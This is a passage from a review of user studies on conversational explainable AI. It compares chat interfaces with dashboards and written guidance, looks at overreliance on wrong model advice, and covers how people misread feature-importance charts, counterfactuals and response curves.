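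The result calls for caution because the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants and the material was easier than many real datasets. The researchers excluded, among others, anyone who justified a final answer by "work-life balance", a decoy feature with random values that the explanations always ranked last. This check removes careless participants, but also people who tried to understand the explanations and failed, which could shift the result in either direction. The researchers chose data made up mostly of categories, such as occupation, after 80 computer science students in a pilot study struggled to remember numerical thresholds in the diabetes data.

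He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared conversation with a dashboard. In their abstract, they report that conversation brought better understanding and more trust, but their statistical tests do not support either claim. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. One group received the advice without explanations. The other four could use the same five explanation methods through different interfaces:

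- a dashboard with a tab for each method;
- a chat that guided people with buttons;
- a similar chat that also compared their reasons with the model's;
- a chat in which GPT-4 answered typed questions.

People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two button-based chats. On one of three trust scales, people who used any of these interfaces scored higher than people who got no explanations, but chat users did not score significantly higher than dashboard users.

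The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three explanation groups on the study's objective measure of understanding, which compares the three features that a person considered most important in their own decision with SHAP's ranking for the model. This measure is imperfect because someone who realised that the model was giving too much weight to income, and decided on other grounds, would score lower despite using good judgement.

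### Making better predictions and plans

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave people a model that they could outperform. It predicted how many bicycles a sharing service would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather, time and season. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced visible oddities, such as higher predicted demand in strong winds. The model was an interpretable type that adds up a contribution from each feature, and participants could see each contribution on a plot.

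Forty-two people with experience in decision-making jobs practised on 16 cases, half of which a machine learning model predicted badly. The researchers warned them that the model was imperfect and gave them feedback on their own predictions and the model's. During practice, one group could question a language model that had access to the prediction model, while the other could consult written questions and answers. Both groups then predicted new cases without assistance or feedback.

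| Measure | Conversation | Written guidance | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | Model: 120.56 |
| Questions about how the model behaves | 50% correct | 47% correct | Guessing: 20% |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | Guessing: 17% |

Participants' average error was 99.31 overall, significantly lower than the model's. Conversation did no better than written guidance on any of the three measures, but a study of this size could reliably detect only a very large difference. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For two groups of n people, the smallest difference that meets this standard, in standard deviations, is roughly

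(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

With 21 people in each group, this comes to 0.86, or about 0.9 after a correction for small samples. The test results imply a standard deviation of about 20 rentals, so conversation would have had to reduce the average error by about 18. The two groups together beat the model by only 21. The data are compatible with conversation being anywhere from about 10 rentals better than written guidance to about 15 worse.

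Kruschel and colleagues observed only a small difference and do not expect a much larger sample to change the result, but an estimate from 42 people is too imprecise to support that prediction. Detecting a modest benefit of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group. The study also lacked a group without any assistance, which the researchers plan to add in their full study. Feedback and common sense about cycling in the wind may have been enough to beat the model, with neither form of help making much difference.

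Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, ran a larger test with a planning program instead of a machine learning model. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The 19 goals were too many to fit into one afternoon. Each goal was worth a set number of points, and the best possible plan scored 27. Participants could ask why a goal was impossible or what they would have to give up for it. One group asked in their own words or picked questions suggested by a language model. The other chose from a fixed list of question types and received template answers. In both groups, the planning program worked out which goals conflicted, but it did not have their point values.

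The language-model group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5. Ten of the 66 people in the first group and nine of the 65 in the second found a plan with the maximum score. Given the spread of scores, the language-model explanations are unlikely to have raised the average by more than about two points, so this study is less likely than the bicycle study to have missed a real effect. People still rated the language-model explanations as significantly more helpful.

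Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to make better plans (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such relationship in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people who engaged most with the conversation performed better. The answers may have helped them, but motivated people may also ask more questions and plan more carefully.

### Accepting wrong advice

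The loan experiment shows how explanations affected people's responses to good and bad advice. The AI was right about seven of the ten applications. The first two rows of the table cover cases where a person's initial decision differed from the AI's advice.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | Chat comparing reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
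| Kept their own answer when it was right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| All final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

Explanations made people much more likely to abandon a correct decision. All four explanation groups did so significantly more often than the group without explanations, and the GPT-4 group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. The button chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so overreliance was a problem with both kinds of interface.

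Explanations may also have helped people accept good advice, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only the simpler button chat did significantly better than no explanation, and the overall test for that row missed the stricter threshold He and colleagues set because they were testing several hypotheses. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average.

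The size of these effects is uncertain because each participant received only three pieces of wrong advice. The second row counts only wrong advice that contradicted a correct first decision, so each person's score is based on very few cases.

### Is the illusion of explanatory depth to blame?

He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe that they understand how something works better than they do. For example, someone can feel familiar with a bicycle but be unable to draw its chain correctly. People in the loan study might have trusted the model's mistakes because a fluent explanation made them feel that they understood the model.

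The study did not measure the illusion directly, which would require comparing what people thought they understood with what they could demonstrate. Its correlations partly fit the theory. People who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features were less likely to keep a correct answer (a correlation of −0.29) and made no better decisions overall (0.05). People who scored well on the objective measure made better decisions (0.33).

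But participants who scored well on the objective measure of understanding were just as likely to give up a correct answer (−0.30). If a false sense of understanding were the cause, real understanding should have made this less likely. The objective measure may not show such an effect because it partly reflects agreement with the model. Participants who generally trusted technology more reported greater understanding and were less likely to keep their own correct answers, so trust could have caused both.

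The GPT-4 group's results are also difficult to explain with this theory. This group relied most heavily on wrong advice, so if the theory were right, its members should have been especially impressed by the explanations. But their ratings of how clear, complete and useful the explanations were did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, and they reported slightly less trust in the system than people with the other explanation interfaces.

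A simpler possibility is that people treated the explanations as arguments for the advice. Most of the methods described why the model had reached its answer, which could sound like a reason to accept it. Some people in the GPT-4 group also asked the chatbot for its opinion, such as whether an applicant was creditworthy. If the chatbot repeated the model's answer, they may have taken this as a second opinion.

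Other studies give mixed evidence for the illusion. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far more confidence than accuracy, and the ratings in *Beyond Satisfaction* fell after users took a test of their mental model. Both results fit the illusion. But in the income study, people who chose their own questions understood the model better but didn't feel that they did. The illusion probably affects some users of explanations, but the loan study doesn't establish that it caused the overreliance.

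### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also misunderstand the explanation itself. Xuan and colleagues examined this in September 2026, starting with the nine interviews about a credit model mentioned earlier. They showed participants three explanations of why an applicant called Alex had received a score of 31:

- a feature importance chart, calculated with SHAP;
- a counterfactual for a higher score;
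- a set of response curves, which showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, participants had to say which features mattered most, whether a particular feature had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions. Participants generally read the displayed information correctly, but when an explanation lacked the answer, they rarely noticed and instead made up a rule to work it out.

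| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People, out of nine | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | What happens if a feature increases | 4 | It counted against Alex, so it must be too low |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | 7 | The ones that have to change must be the important ones |
| Counterfactual | Whether a feature helped or hurt | 4 | It has to go up, so it must have hurt |
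| Response curves | Which features mattered most | 9 | The steepest curve matters most |
| Response curves | How other applicants' scores would change | 9 | The same trends apply to everyone |

The glucose curve shows how a patient's risk score would change if her glucose changed, while the glucose bar shows how much glucose contributed to her current score. The rule about the steepest curve makes it easy to confuse the two. In the simple linear model described earlier, each point of glucose adds 0.004 to the risk score, so glucose might well have the steepest curve. But a patient with average glucose would get a glucose bar of zero, because glucose doesn't account for any of the difference between her score and the average.

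Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations", after a software engineering term for simplifications that work only until hidden details start to matter. A response curve is clear enough when people ask how the score would change, but to answer questions about importance they need to know how the software produced the curve, which the picture doesn't show.

The researchers then showed participants all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Participants tended to stick with a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant had ranked the features by their curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to match, and concluded that the curves were a valid guide to importance.

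Extra explanations from a chatbot often failed too. After reading about feature importance, one participant still asked why they couldn't rank the features from the curves, which they said they would rather use. The chatbot had given a correct answer but hadn't explained what was wrong with the participant's method.

### Correcting the misreading

Xuan and colleagues based their redesign on research into how people give up misconceptions. Correct information alone often fails to displace a false belief. Identifying the belief, explaining why it is wrong and offering an alternative works better. Their system, Explanation Navigator, therefore uses a written description of what each method is for, how it works and which conclusions it cannot support.

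Suppose someone looking at the response curves asks which feature matters most. The system replies that each curve shows how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed, but not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then displays a feature importance chart and explains why this chart answers the question. The curves stay on the screen so the user can compare them with the chart.

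An online experiment with 316 people tested the two parts of this reply. Each person saw either feature importance charts or response curves for two applicants. One group received only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group used a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation, and a third used the full system, which also supplied a suitable alternative. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant.

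The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. Participants could answer only four from the explanation on display. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Explanation | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Limits and an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
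| Response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full system raised these scores by 37.0 and 44.2 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, and all the differences within each row are statistically significant. Scores on the four answerable questions also rose with the full system, by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation, so people had become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Simply choosing "cannot tell" more often would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions. People still drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

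This is the strongest evidence that a dialogue can correct misreadings, but it doesn't show that dialogue is necessary. The first group's short note described what the explanation communicated, but no group received a written list of the explanation's limits. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study. No group used a chatbot that supplied another explanation without pointing out the limits of the first, so the claim that extra explanations aren't enough rests on the nine interviews.

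Satisfaction ratings would have been a misleading measure of the intervention. People who saw feature importance charts and learned only about their limits understood the charts better than people who weren't told about those limits, but rated them as less detailed. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand.

### Why the results differ

The comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. The table lists what people in each study gained from conversation that the comparison group lacked.

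| Study | What conversation added | Effect on objective scores |
|---|---|---|
| *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* | A human expert's answers | Better |
| *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* | A choice of what to read | Better |
| Xuan and colleagues | Warnings about limits and, in one group, further explanations | Better |
| He and colleagues | A chat in place of dashboard tabs | No clear difference with buttons; worse on two measures with GPT-4 |
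| Kruschel and colleagues | Answers to people's own questions | No difference detected |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Free wording and suggested questions | No difference detected |

In the last three studies, the comparison group could also choose what to look up, by opening a tab, a written answer or a question from a list. In the income study, the comparison group received everything at once, while the other group's "conversation" consisted of clicking on prepared questions. Being able to choose may therefore matter more than being able to chat. This pattern comes from comparing a few very different studies after the fact, so it needs a direct test. The CXAI experiments also suggest that useful content can help without dialogue, because students there predicted a classifier's behaviour better after reading other people's notes than after browsing raw results.

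People may also want different interfaces for different purposes. In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues had five people with healthcare backgrounds use both a chat and a dashboard to examine the same heart disease model with the same explanation methods. Participants found the chat easier to start with, while the dashboard let them see information about one patient and about the whole model side by side. All three interviewees recommended combining the two. Five people are too few to compare accuracy meaningfully.

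The tasks also differed. The three studies with clear gains tested whether people could predict a model, choose between models or interpret an explanation. The other three also asked for decisions about loans, bicycles or a family's afternoon, which depend on more than understanding the software. Someone can know which features led to a loan recommendation and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Understanding a model improves decisions mainly when it reveals where the model goes wrong. The bicycle study made the model's errors unusually easy to notice by including many large ones and giving people feedback on them.

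The explainers also differed in ability. A human expert can notice when someone has misunderstood the previous answer, while the button chats followed a script. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1-mini, which powered the chats in the loan and planning studies, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models might explain better, but they might also be more persuasive when the advice is wrong.

How much people engaged with the explanations could explain some of the remaining differences. Conversations with the human expert averaged 27 turns, and Xuan and colleagues required each person in the chatbot groups to ask at least ten questions. In contrast, Kruschel and colleagues describe their participants' use of assistance as modest, and half of the conversations in the planning study ended after one question and one answer. But more time with an explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision.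 In the loan study, people in the GPT-4 group spent 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, and were the most likely to abandon a correct answer.
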